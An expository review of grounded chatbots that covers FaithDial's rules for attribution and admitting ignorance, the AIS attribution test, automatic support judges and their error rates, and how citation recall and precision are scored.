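# Behavioural requirements for chatbots that answer from sources: attributing claims, keeping the conversation going and admitting ignorance

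## What is asked of a chatbot that answers from sources

A knowledge-grounded conversational system is a chatbot meant to base its replies on a given body of text, such as an encyclopedia, a company's help pages or the results of a web search. An ordinary chatbot can state facts without such a text because its language model learned many of them in training. But some of what the model learned is wrong or out of date, and users cannot trace it to a source. The usual remedy is to have the chatbot answer from a text that people can inspect and update.

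Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, set three rules for a chatbot that is given a source text. The chatbot should give only information that the text supports, give it conversationally, and, when the text doesn't answer the user's question, admit ignorance while still moving the conversation forward.

### A history, a source and a reply

At turn n of a conversation, the system receives the history H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁), which is everything both speakers have said so far, and the source K = (k₁, …, kⱼ), which is the pieces of text it may draw on. It must then write the next utterance, uₙ. Researchers call a reply attributable (many write "faithful" or "grounded") if K fully supports it, and they call any content that K does not support a hallucination, even if it is true. This definition is stricter than everyday usage. If K contains only a definition of surfing, a correct mention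 of Hawaii's famous surfing beaches still counts as a hallucination.

In the simplest version of the task, K is a single sentence already chosen as relevant, so researchers can study the writing separately from the search.

Working systems have to find K for themselves, and most do so by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever converts the user's input x and every passage z into lists of numbers, scores each passage by how well its list matches that of the input, and keeps the best few. A generator, which is a language model, then reads the input with a passage attached and writes the output y. In one of their two versions the probability of an output is

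p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. An answer comes out as likely overall if high-scoring passages make it likely.

This formula does not confine y to what the passages contain. Lewis and colleagues found that their model correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage held the answer, presumably from what it had learned in training. They counted this as an advantage, which it is for a quiz, but these answers would violate the requirement that a chatbot say only what K supports, even though they are correct.

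Conversation makes the search harder. According to *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), the retriever has to work from a whole dialogue instead of one question, and has to find material that can sustain a conversation instead of a single fact. The paper's best models still cut hallucinated replies by over 60% compared with models that had no retrieval. A user's message may also make no sense on its own. In an example from *MTRAG*, a test set of multi-turn conversations (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), the user learns who runs Apple and then types only "its address?", which the system must first rewrite as a full question about Apple's address. Even with such rewriting, the best retriever tested placed 89% of the relevant passages among its top five on the first turn of a conversation and only 47% on later turns. So K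 can lack an answer that the wider collection of documents contains.

Recent systems follow a less fixed sequence of steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts fixed pipelines, in which the designer decides when a search happens, with agents, in which the model chooses at run time whether to search, what for and how often. With an agent, K is whatever the model has gathered by the time it replies.

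### Wizard of Wikipedia

The three rules came out of dissatisfaction with the conversations that people were using to train models on the one-sentence version of the task. The best known collection of these conversations is *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), which paired up paid online workers. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner, and the other, the wizard, played someone knowledgeable. Before each reply, the wizard saw about 61 candidate sentences from Wikipedia, which the apprentice could not see, and clicked the one most relevant to the planned reply or an option for using no sentence (chosen 6.2% of the time). The workers produced 22,311 dialogues, on topics from Gouda cheese to Arnold Schwarzenegger, which were intended for training a model to take over the wizard's role.

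Wizards had instructions not to parrot the sentence and to present what they knew in a fun and engaging way, and they did this well. In one sample dialogue the apprentice is a lifeguard, and the wizard turns a Wikipedia sentence about lifeguards who also carry out mountain rescues into a friendly remark and a question. A little later the wizard mentions having spent time around beaches and not being a strong swimmer, which no sentence on the screen supports.

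Such remarks are the norm. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists check 200 wizard replies against the chosen sentence. The linguists judged 19.7% wholly hallucinated and another 42.3% partly so. For FaithDial, an overlapping team then checked many more replies from the collection and found that 71.4% contained hallucination and only 20.9% were faithful. The rest were empty pleasantries or replies that K supported but that ignored what the apprentice had said.

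The 71.4% figure is not a rate of falsehood, because many hallucinated replies may well be true. About half of those in the linguists' sample disclosed something about the speaker, such as a feeling or a personal experience, and a worker who writes "I just love ice cream" may well mean it. The auditors also applied a standard that the wizards had not been given, since the wizards' job was to be good company. These replies become a problem when a chatbot learns from them, because the same sentence is false when a chatbot produces it.

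### Why models copied the habit and made it worse

Training of this kind adjusts a model to make the human's actual reply more probable, given H and K. It includes no separate reward for staying within K, so if most of the human replies go beyond K, the training rewards the model for doing the same.

Models can hallucinate more often than imitation of their training data would explain. The linguists in the earlier audit also judged 200 replies from each of several trained models. GPT2, a language model from 2019, hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, compared with 62.0% for the humans. Replies with no supported content at all rose most, from 19.7% for the humans to 66.0% for GPT2. DoHA, a model with a separate mechanism for attending to the document, hallucinated in 68.5% of its replies, less than GPT2 but still more than the humans.

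Dziri and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for the excess but did not test them. A model writes word by word, so one stray word can lead to more. Systems also pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so they may miss a well-supported reply that the model ranked highest. Models may also reproduce habits of the internet text on which they were first trained.

Later work on language models suggests a further reason. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that when a model is asked a question beyond its knowledge, its invented answer tends to mirror the replies attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is the later, smaller round of training that shapes a model for a task). *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) showed that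 models learn examples containing new facts slowly, and that their tendency to hallucinate rises in proportion as they learn them. Neither study used Wizard of Wikipedia, but its examples also contain unfamiliar facts, such as a wizard's beach holidays. Neither K nor earlier training could supply these facts, so a model can learn from the example only that a reply of this sort should contain something personal.

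A chatbot evidently has to do more than avoid hallucination. CTRL, one of the models in the audit, is GPT2 with added control codes that steer it towards objective statements that K supports. Its hallucination rate was only 36.0%, but the linguists judged 42.0% of its replies uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts or all of K, ignoring what the other speaker had just said.

### The three rules

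FaithDial keeps the two roles but makes the wizard openly a bot. The human, now called the seeker, may say anything, including opinions and facts from outside K. The bot must rely only on K, and Dziri and colleagues describe its obligations as follows.

- **Attribution.** The bot gives information that is attributable to K, which they define formally as logical consequence.
- **Conversation.** It phrases the content of K naturally, supports further discussion with questions and invites the user's opinions.
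- **Ignorance.** Where K does not include the answer, it acknowledges that it does not know, and still moves the conversation forward using K.

Under the rule on admitting ignorance, a model should say that it does not know when K does not contain the answer, even if it learned the right answer in training. The last clause matters because a bot that answered every question with a bare "I don't know" would never hallucinate but would be useless. The researchers describe the attribution rule as being "truthful", but it requires agreement with K, so a claim can satisfy the rule and still be false if K is wrong.

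Their worked example shows the rules in use. A seeker says they would love to learn to surf but are terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. K is one sentence defining surfing as a sport in which the rider travels on the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore.

The original human wizard replied with "I absolutely love to surf", called riding on the forward face of a wave exhilarating, and asked whether there were many sharks nearby. The annotators marked this reply as a partial hallucination because the description of the wave comes from K but the love of surfing does not. The edited reply opens by saying that the bot cannot surf, being "just your virtual bot". This replaces the invented hobby, which broke the attribution rule, with the admission that the ignorance rule requires. The reply then says sorry about the fear of sharks, which serves the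 conversation rule (the editors were told to show empathy when a seeker mentioned something very unfortunate). Next it asks whether the seeker knew that a surfer can ride either face of a wave, usually ending up close to shore. This question paraphrases K, so it satisfies the attribution rule, and it keeps the conversation going after the admission. Strictly, neither the apology nor the statement about being a bot follows from a sentence defining surfing, so the attribution rule already has to allow some remarks that are not about the topic.

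In the original dialogue, the seeker next asked where the wizard liked to surf. This no longer made sense, so the editor replaced it with a question about whether there are waves outside the ocean. K at this point was a sentence stating that waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers, as standing waves or tidal bores. The original wizard had described "a little hidden cove near me" and said the best waves were in the Pacific. The edited reply drops both details because neither can be attributed to K, and answers that lakes and rivers have standing waves. It keeps the wizard's closing question, whether the seeker has ever watched people surf, because it contains no factual claim and invites an answer.

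### Building the dataset by editing

The researchers repaired old dialogues because editing is quicker than writing from scratch and much of the old material was sound. Editing also produces a hallucinated and a faithful version of the same turn, which is useful for training. The researchers preferred Wizard of Wikipedia to two similar collections, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, because far fewer of its replies were entirely hallucinated and its source texts were short, about 27 words on average.

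They discarded conversations with no recorded source sentence, kept those the seeker had opened, and recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates had to pass a 20-question test and a pilot round, and a linguistics student checked work daily. Ten workers remained. For each wizard reply, the workers first decided whether K supported it. They replaced unsupported content with a paraphrase of K, and could not copy segments of K outright. They added something from K to empty replies such as "That's nice", and rewrote replies that ignored the seeker to fit the conversation.

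The finished dataset has 5,649 dialogues. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the seeker's. Three new workers judged a sample of 500 edited replies and, by majority vote, rated 94.4% of them faithful.

The surfing example shows a drawback of editing. The person who rewrote the seeker's question could see K, and K happens to answer the new question neatly. Real users cannot see K, so the dialogues may run more smoothly than a live conversation would.

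The rules can also conflict, and most of the difficulties are of this kind. A chatbot that sticks closely to K may ignore what the user has said. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on FaithDial stay faithful to K but largely ignore the conversation history. When a user whose sister bakes in France asked about working in a different country, one model gave the number of bakeries in France as well as in Germany. It is also hard to decide when a chatbot should decline a question, because a cautious one will decline questions that K answers and a bold one will invent answers. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry to a contest on multi-turn conversations that came second of 38 teams at finding passages, but 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the two rankings that involved writing replies, mainly because it made no provision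 for unanswerable questions. In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on sources that included bank and telecom web pages, and found that some now admit ignorance often, but most still answer vague questions when they should ask what the user meant. It is also unclear how warm a reply can be when K contains no warmth, when continuing with K after admitting ignorance becomes changing the subject, and how much of what a chatbot says will be true even if it meets all these requirements.

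## Attribution: deciding whether a source supports a reply

To apply the attribution rule, someone has to decide whether K supports a given reply. Researchers have mostly used two definitions of support, one from logic and one based on what an ordinary reader would accept.

### Logical consequence and "according to"

In FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues define a reply uₙ as faithful to K if K has some non-empty subset Γ such that

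Γ ⊨ uₙ.

The symbol ⊨ stands for logical consequence, which means that no interpretation makes every sentence in Γ true and uₙ false. A reply may combine several sentences of K, but it has to be based on at least one.

The definition is exact, but it fits ordinary text poorly. Sources rarely state everything an inference needs, such as the fact that November comes after February. They can also contradict each other. In standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, so if a search returned two pages with different dates for the same event, any reply would count as faithful.

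The other definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), relies on a reader's judgement instead of a proof. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement s attributable to a passage P if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The hearer knows the language and something about the world, and so can fill small gaps that logic leaves open. But real hearers differ in what they know and how much they will assume. Neither definition requires the source to be correct.

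### George Harrison's age

Rashkin and colleagues explain their definition with a short conversation. A user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it was released, and the system replies "he was 25 years old".

Nobody can check this reply on its own, because "he" could be anyone. The first step is therefore to restate it as an explicature, a linguistics term for a sentence that keeps the original's meaning in context but that a reader can understand without the context. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The shorter "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not enough, because it leaves out when he was that age. Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", a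 reader could not tell which band "the band" referred to, and the test would stop there.

The passage, P, is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and describes "Wonderwall Music" as his debut solo album, released in November 1968. It does not state his age at the time. A reader has to subtract 1943 from 1968 to get 25 and check that his birthday had passed by November. The reader also has to make the easy inference that "his" in "his debut solo album" refers to Harrison. After these steps it is reasonable to say "According to P, George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", so the reply is attributable.

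Under FaithDial's definition, the verdict depends on how much background knowledge one adds to K. The passage entails Harrison's age only when combined with some arithmetic and the order of the months, which most people would allow. Another example from Rashkin and colleagues is harder. A passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the reply is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions, which the passage specifies only for the first film.

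### Four conditions and two questions

In the full definition, a sentence s in its context meets AIS if four conditions hold:

1. The system provides the passage or passages P along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in its context.
3. The explicature of s is a standalone proposition, meaning a statement that a reader can understand knowing only the time at which someone made it.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P" followed by the explicature.

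The time matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was true in 2021 but would have been false in 2010. Under the first condition, a system that shows no source fails however accurate it is. Citation scores build on the same idea.

Human raters answer two yes-or-no questions instead of working through these definitions. They first see the conversation and the reply, without the source, and say whether they can interpret all of the information in the reply. If they can, they then see the source and say whether it fully supports that information. The instructions suggest putting "according to the document" in front of the reply to see whether the result is accurate. A reply fails even if it adds only a small unsupported detail, such as "late 1904" when the document dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904. Raters can also set aside items that nobody could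 judge, such as one whose document refers to "the event" but never names it.

Rashkin and colleagues hide the source while raters answer the first question, because people are used to cooperating in conversation and will forgive a vague reply if they can guess what it means. A rater who can see a passage about Harrison will read an unclear "he" as Harrison and then find that the passage supports the reply, even though the reply didn't make clear who "he" was. Hiding the source was crucial for keeping raters strict in the team's experiments.

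The raters also had to ignore whether a reply was relevant. When a user asked what era the British Invasion in music happened in, one model listed bands at the forefront of the movement. Raters followed the instructions correctly in marking the reply as attributable, although it didn't answer the question.

### What trained raters found

The raters were nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad with no background in linguistics, trained over several rounds. Five of them judged each item, and the majority decided. Rashkin and colleagues took 200 examples from each system on each of four datasets. For Wizard of Wikipedia, they used only replies to messages containing a question mark, to avoid small talk. The last column of the table covers only the replies that raters could interpret.

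| Who wrote the replies (Wizard of Wikipedia) | Interpretable | Attributable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wizard of Wikipedia model | 84.4% | 19.8% |
| T5, a general language model | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| Dodecadialogue, a model trained on many dialogue tasks | 100.0% | 60.1% |
| T5 with control codes | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| Human wizards | 100.0% | 15.6% |

The control codes are the same kind as CTRL's. The human figure of 15.6% is close to the 20.9% of faithful replies that FaithDial found in its own audit, though the two papers used different samples and procedures. A high score does not guarantee sensible conversation. When a user asked about a good age to have kids, the controlled model replied that "a good parent may be referred to as a 'good parent'", which raters marked as uninterpretable.

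On QReCC, a collection of conversational questions and answers, Rashkin and colleagues checked that the test measures what it should by including a version of T5 that never saw the document. About 15% of its replies were both interpretable and attributable, compared with about 86% for the version that saw the document.

Pairs of raters agreed on whether the source supported the reply 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Two of the paper's authors then acted as experts, rating 50 examples from each of two datasets and settling their differences by discussion. Raters agreed with the experts less than with each other. On QReCC, they matched the expert verdict on support 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.54.

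The experts were usually stricter than the raters, and on QReCC the two groups disagreed mostly about names. In one case a user asked which charity John Mayer works for, and the reply said he had created the Back to You fund. The passage attributes the fund to "mayer". Raters accepted the reply, but the experts did not, since the passage might be about another Mayer. That seems harsh, because the passage later mentions "exclusive john mayer items". The raters could be strict about names too. Three of five rejected a reply about an award won by Ann Veneman because the document called her only "she" and "veneman". Rashkin and colleagues concluded that guidelines have to settle such questions in advance, including whether a surname is enough to identify someone.

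### Replies that fall outside the test

The attribution rule, read literally, forbids much of what the other two rules require. For instance, the definition of surfing in the earlier example does not entail "I don't know", because the definition could be true even if the chatbot knew the answer.

Questions cause a different problem. "Have you ever watched people surf?" is neither true nor false, so nothing can entail it. Yet FaithDial's definition, taken literally, would pass every question, because no question is false under any interpretation where K is true. That includes "Did you know that sharks never attack surfers?", which is a claim in the form of a question.

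FaithDial's workers evidently did not apply the definition literally. Of the replies they labelled as entailed by K, 13.0% consisted only of disclosures (remarks about the speaker's own thoughts or situation) and another 8.6% only of questions. For more than a fifth of these replies, the label must have meant something closer to "contains nothing objectionable".

BEGIN, a test set for automatic judges, has a separate category for such replies. To build the test set, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, 2021) collected about 12,000 replies from four kinds of model, each trained on three sets of conversations. Three raters then sorted each reply into one of three categories.

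- **Fully attributable:** the source supports all the information in the reply (23.5% of replies).
- **Not attributable:** the reply contains at least some information that the source does not verify (70.1%).
- **Generic:** the reply is too vague to convey any new information, as with "Hello there!" or "I don't know about that" (6.4%).

The generic category exists because a judge should not rate greetings and acknowledgements as harshly as a misleading claim, and because a chatbot does better to admit ignorance than to invent something. Agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.7. In a pilot, the researchers also tried to divide the unattributable replies into unsupported, contradictory and off-topic ones, but found the boundaries too hard to define.

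BEGIN's generic category suits a reply that consists entirely of "I don't know", but FaithDial's preferred reply is an admission followed by a fact from K, and BEGIN gives the whole reply a single label. The generic category also does not distinguish a chatbot that admits ignorance because K lacks the answer from one that overlooked an answer in K.

Rashkin and colleagues instead limit what AIS applies to. Their third condition excludes questions. They say the framework does not apply to commands either, and they did not test it on chit-chat. For replies that mix statements and questions, they suggest that later work might rate only the statements, or might check what a question presupposes, which would catch the question about sharks. They are unsure how to rate a chatbot meant to both inform and entertain, and even whether systems that blur the two should exist.

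A natural compromise is to go through a reply sentence by sentence, apply the "according to" test to every claim about the topic, including claims inside questions, and leave the rest to the other rules. In the edited surfing reply, K would then have to support the claim that a surfer can ride either face of a wave, but not the apology. Remarks about the speaker are harder to classify. K supports neither "I'm just your virtual bot" nor "I absolutely love to surf", but only the first is acceptable, because it is true of a chatbot. To tell them apart, a judge needs some facts about the chatbot as well as K.

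### Automatic judges

By the end of the AIS study, raters took about 73 seconds to judge each conversational reply. With five raters, that is about six minutes of work per reply, so most developers use a model as the judge.

The older kind of judge is an entailment classifier, a language model trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The developer enters K as the first sentence and the reply as the second. No classifier that Dziri and colleagues tested on BEGIN scored above 46% on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a judge finds with how often it is right. The labels may partly explain the low scores. The researchers treated "neutral" as equivalent to "generic", but many hallucinations are also neutral because they make claims that K doesn't mention.

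The FaithDial team trained a classifier for the simpler choice between faithful and hallucinated, using 34,000 original and edited wizard replies. It correctly classified 86.5% of similar test replies and 71.6% of those in BEGIN. However, it was much too lenient with models trained on FaithDial. It flagged 4.3% of the replies from one such model, a version of T5, whereas human raters found hallucination in 23.2% of a sample. The classifier had learned to recognise faithful replies from the same edited replies that the model had learned to imitate, so it was probably responding partly to their style.

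Developers now often use a general-purpose language model to judge whether a source supports a reply. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave GPT-4o sentences from 45 entries to a research competition, each with the passage it cited. They asked whether the support was full, partial or absent, and suggested that GPT-4o apply the "according to" test. Professional assessors graded the same pairs. When assessors hadn't seen GPT-4o's grade, theirs matched it 56% of the time. On a different set of topics, where assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, the grades matched 72% of the time. Some of the difference may come from assessors deferring to the model.

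The assessors also made mistakes. Another person regraded 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the assessor about a third of the time. Assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere. GPT-4o tended to miss the ends of sentences and to give partial credit when a passage only shared the sentence's theme. It also failed to distinguish police from security specialists. GPT-4o was more lenient overall. In the part graded from scratch, it found no support in 1,211 cases, compared with 2,338 for the assessors.

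Newer models agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators who labelled the same 49 claims agreed on 87.8% of them. Several model judges agreed with one of these annotators on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 was stricter, flagging 12 claims that this annotator had accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast was lenient and agreed with people least.

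A model and human raters can give similar average scores but disagree about individual replies. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a university policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for how well the retrieved text supported them. GPT-5.4's average score was 1.667 and the human average was 1.632, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.40.

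Model judges and people also disagree about the kind of failure. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with an expert's and found least agreement on claims the model considered refuted, because it was often debatable whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just failed to mention it. The same difficulty had also arisen in BEGIN. This disagreement matters little for the attribution test, because both kinds of claim fail it.

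### Typical errors

The most persistent error judges make is relying on shared words. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges and found that in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source. The same judges often rejected supported claims that paraphrased heavily. The older judges tested on BEGIN had both faults too. This is a problem for anyone training a chatbot on FaithDial's rules, which call for natural paraphrase, because a judge may reject a reply that follows them and accept one that copies K but changes a detail.

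Judges also make errors when the source or the reply is long. Some can read only a few hundred words at once, so they check a long document piece by piece and tend to reject a claim that joins facts from distant parts. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that one commercial judge, reading whole summaries of news articles, caught only 21 of the 57 that contained something unsupported. The system their company sells, which combines three models and checks each part of a claim separately, caught 33.

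Small judges also do poorly on inferences that take several steps, such as the one about Harrison's age. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck, a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters, with o1, a much larger general model. On a set of claims that need complex reasoning, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 75.1 on macro F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

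### Reading a judge's score

The usual benchmark for judges is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets in which people have marked claims as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) gives as

BAcc = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)).

The judge accepts TP of the supported claims and rejects FN of them, and it rejects TN of the unsupported claims and accepts FP of them. The score is therefore the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 15,102 of the 16,371 claims in the largest dataset are supported. A judge that accepted every claim there would have an accuracy of 92% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

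Progress on this benchmark has been slow. The two best judges that Godbole and Jia tested averaged 76.2% and 77.4% on its validation data. In November 2026, the best single model had a score of about 79.5% on the test data, as did Hobbs and Hinson's combined system.

Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark itself. After removing claims that nobody could verify, Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including these 11, and found about 16% mislabelled or ambiguous. An example can be ambiguous because the document doesn't give a person's full name, as in the John Mayer case. On the cleaned examples, the best judge, o1 with nine worked examples in its instructions, reached a macro F1 of 88.7.

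Two judges with similar scores can make different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson found that two commercial judges each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, while a stricter general-purpose model scored about 80% on both. Godbole and Jia found that, on 5 of 14 datasets, their two best judges agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected.

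These differences affect any estimate of how often a chatbot hallucinates. Suppose that a share r of its claims is unsupported, and that the judge accepts a share k of the supported claims and catches a share c of the unsupported ones. The judge will then report an error rate of

m = r·c + (1 − r)(1 − k).

With k = 0.89 and c = 0.67, a chatbot with a true error rate of 10% has a measured rate of 16.6%, because false alarms about the many supported claims outnumber the errors that the judge misses. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is 39%. This judge overestimates any rate below 25% and underestimates any rate above it, so the gap between good and bad chatbots looks smaller than it is. Godbole and Jia did find judges overestimating the error rate on some datasets and underestimating it on others.

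If k and c are known, the true rate is r = (m + k − 1) / (k + c − 1). But both vary widely between datasets, so developers cannot take them from a leaderboard and have to measure them on human-labelled replies from their own chatbot.

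## Citations: showing which source supports which claim

A judge who applies the "according to" test sees both the reply and K, but a chatbot's user usually sees only the reply. A citation is a visible pointer from a claim to the passage said to support it. It lets the user apply the same test, which makes unsupported claims easier to catch. Adding a citation doesn't make the claim itself any better supported.

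How easily a reader can check a citation depends on what it points to. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, in which systems cite 100-word passages, partly because people can check those more easily than the entire web pages that commercial systems such as Bing Chat cited. Even a short passage takes care to check, as the mistakes of Thakur and colleagues' assessors show.

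### Ways of producing citations

Many systems have the model write citations along with the answer. The developer numbers the retrieved passages, adds them to the question and instructs the model to put the right numbers after each statement. The model predicts these numbers as it does any other text, so nothing forces them to be correct. It can pick the wrong number, cite a passage that mentions the same names but doesn't support the statement, or leave the citation out. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, found that models tended to omit citations when answering yes-or-no questions. On a set of biomedical questions with an average of five documents each, 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two documents.

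A system can also write the answer first and match passages to it afterwards. This works badly if the model wrote the answer without seeing any passages. In one ALCE experiment, ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions from memory, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% when ChatGPT had read five passages first. But the citations fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6%. When an answer from memory includes a detail that no passage contains, the retriever can only attach the closest match, which won't support that detail.

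Matching citations to a finished answer works much better if the model wrote the answer from the passages. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the citations from Llama-3.1-70B's answers and had a much smaller model, specially trained for the task, add new ones. The share of fully supported statements fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, but the share of sound citations rose from 58.1% to 65.9%.

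A stricter approach is to make the model quote. In FullCite, a system built by Yeginbergen and colleagues, every claim comes with a document's identifier and an exact quotation from that document. One version enforces this while the model writes. A small program tracks whether the model is in the middle of a claim, an identifier or a quotation, and allows only words that fit. Inside a quotation, it allows only words that continue the document's text. This ensures that the quotation appears in the document, although it may not support the claim. The model sometimes fails to produce anything in the required form. The system then tries again with more randomness, up to three times, and discards the output if it still fails. Another version lets the model quote freely and then replaces a slightly wrong quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document.

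Without supplied text, a model can only write references from memory, and it often invents them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, mention earlier studies that found hallucination rates of 86% and up to 91.4% for such references. Huang and colleagues let their model cite only titles from a known list, which prevented invented titles but not incorrect citations of real ones, and trained it to connect facts with the documents they came from. This improved the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over appending each document's title to its text during training.

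Some systems try to repair bad citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a guard for research assistants. When an automatic judge flags a citation, the guard ranks the other available passages and moves the citation to the top-ranked one only if the judge accepts that passage, so the guard repeats the judge's mistakes.

### Citation recall and precision

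Researchers score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that do some work in supporting their claims. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge both:

recall = (claims that their citations, taken together, fully support) / (claims that need support)

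precision = (T_full + T_part) / N.

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_full is the number that fully support their claim. T_part is the number that support part of their claim, counted only when the claim's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

Liu and colleagues require support for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt questions to the user and statements about the system itself, which would include the remark about being a virtual bot in FaithDial's surfing reply.

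ALCE automates the two measures with an entailment classifier, φ, which outputs 1 if a text supports a statement and 0 if it doesn't. A statement s with a set of citations C has a recall of 1 if C is not empty and

φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1.

A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support s alone and the other citations don't need it, that is, if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

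A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose that a chatbot gives the following answer about an imaginary bridge, with four claims and five citations, A to E.

| Claim | Cited passages | Content of the passages |
|---|---|---|
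| The Alder Bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry. | A, B | A gives both facts. B mentions only the ferry. |
| It is 420 metres long and has two lanes. | C, D | C gives the length and D the number of lanes. |
| It closed for repairs in 2019. | E | E is about repairs to a different bridge. |
| About 9,000 vehicles cross it each day. | none | |

The citations fully support the first two claims, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. The traffic figure may well be correct, and K may contain it, but it lowers recall because it has no citation.

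For precision, A counts because it supports its claim alone. C and D count because the second claim needs both. B is redundant because A already covers everything in it, and E supports nothing. Precision is therefore 3/5, or 60%, by either method. Researchers often combine the two measures into their harmonic mean, F1, which here is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%.

If B had also given the year, it would have counted, because neither method penalises a second source that fully supports a claim. Gao and colleagues allow extra sources because human writers cite them for credibility, and readers may want them for topics such as medical advice.

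The two methods can disagree about partial support. Suppose the second claim also cited a passage F that gives the length. Human judges following Liu and colleagues would count C, D and F. Both C and F would be irrelevant under ALCE's rule, because removing either one leaves the claim supported, even though the claim needs one of them.

A system can also do well on both measures without being useful. Gao and colleagues showed that a chatbot would get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it. For this reason, ALCE also measures whether the answer is fluent and correct.

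Citations can also be attached to the wrong part of an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The reply attaches five citations to the title and the word "novel", but none to "three months", the answer to the user's question.

### Scores since 2023

The first results were poor. In ALCE, ChatGPT had a recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% on ambiguous factual questions. On open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time. A simple remedy, sampling four answers and keeping the one with the highest automatic recall, raised recall on the factual questions to 84.8%. That figure is somewhat inflated because the same classifier chose and scored the answers, but human raters also saw an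 improvement.

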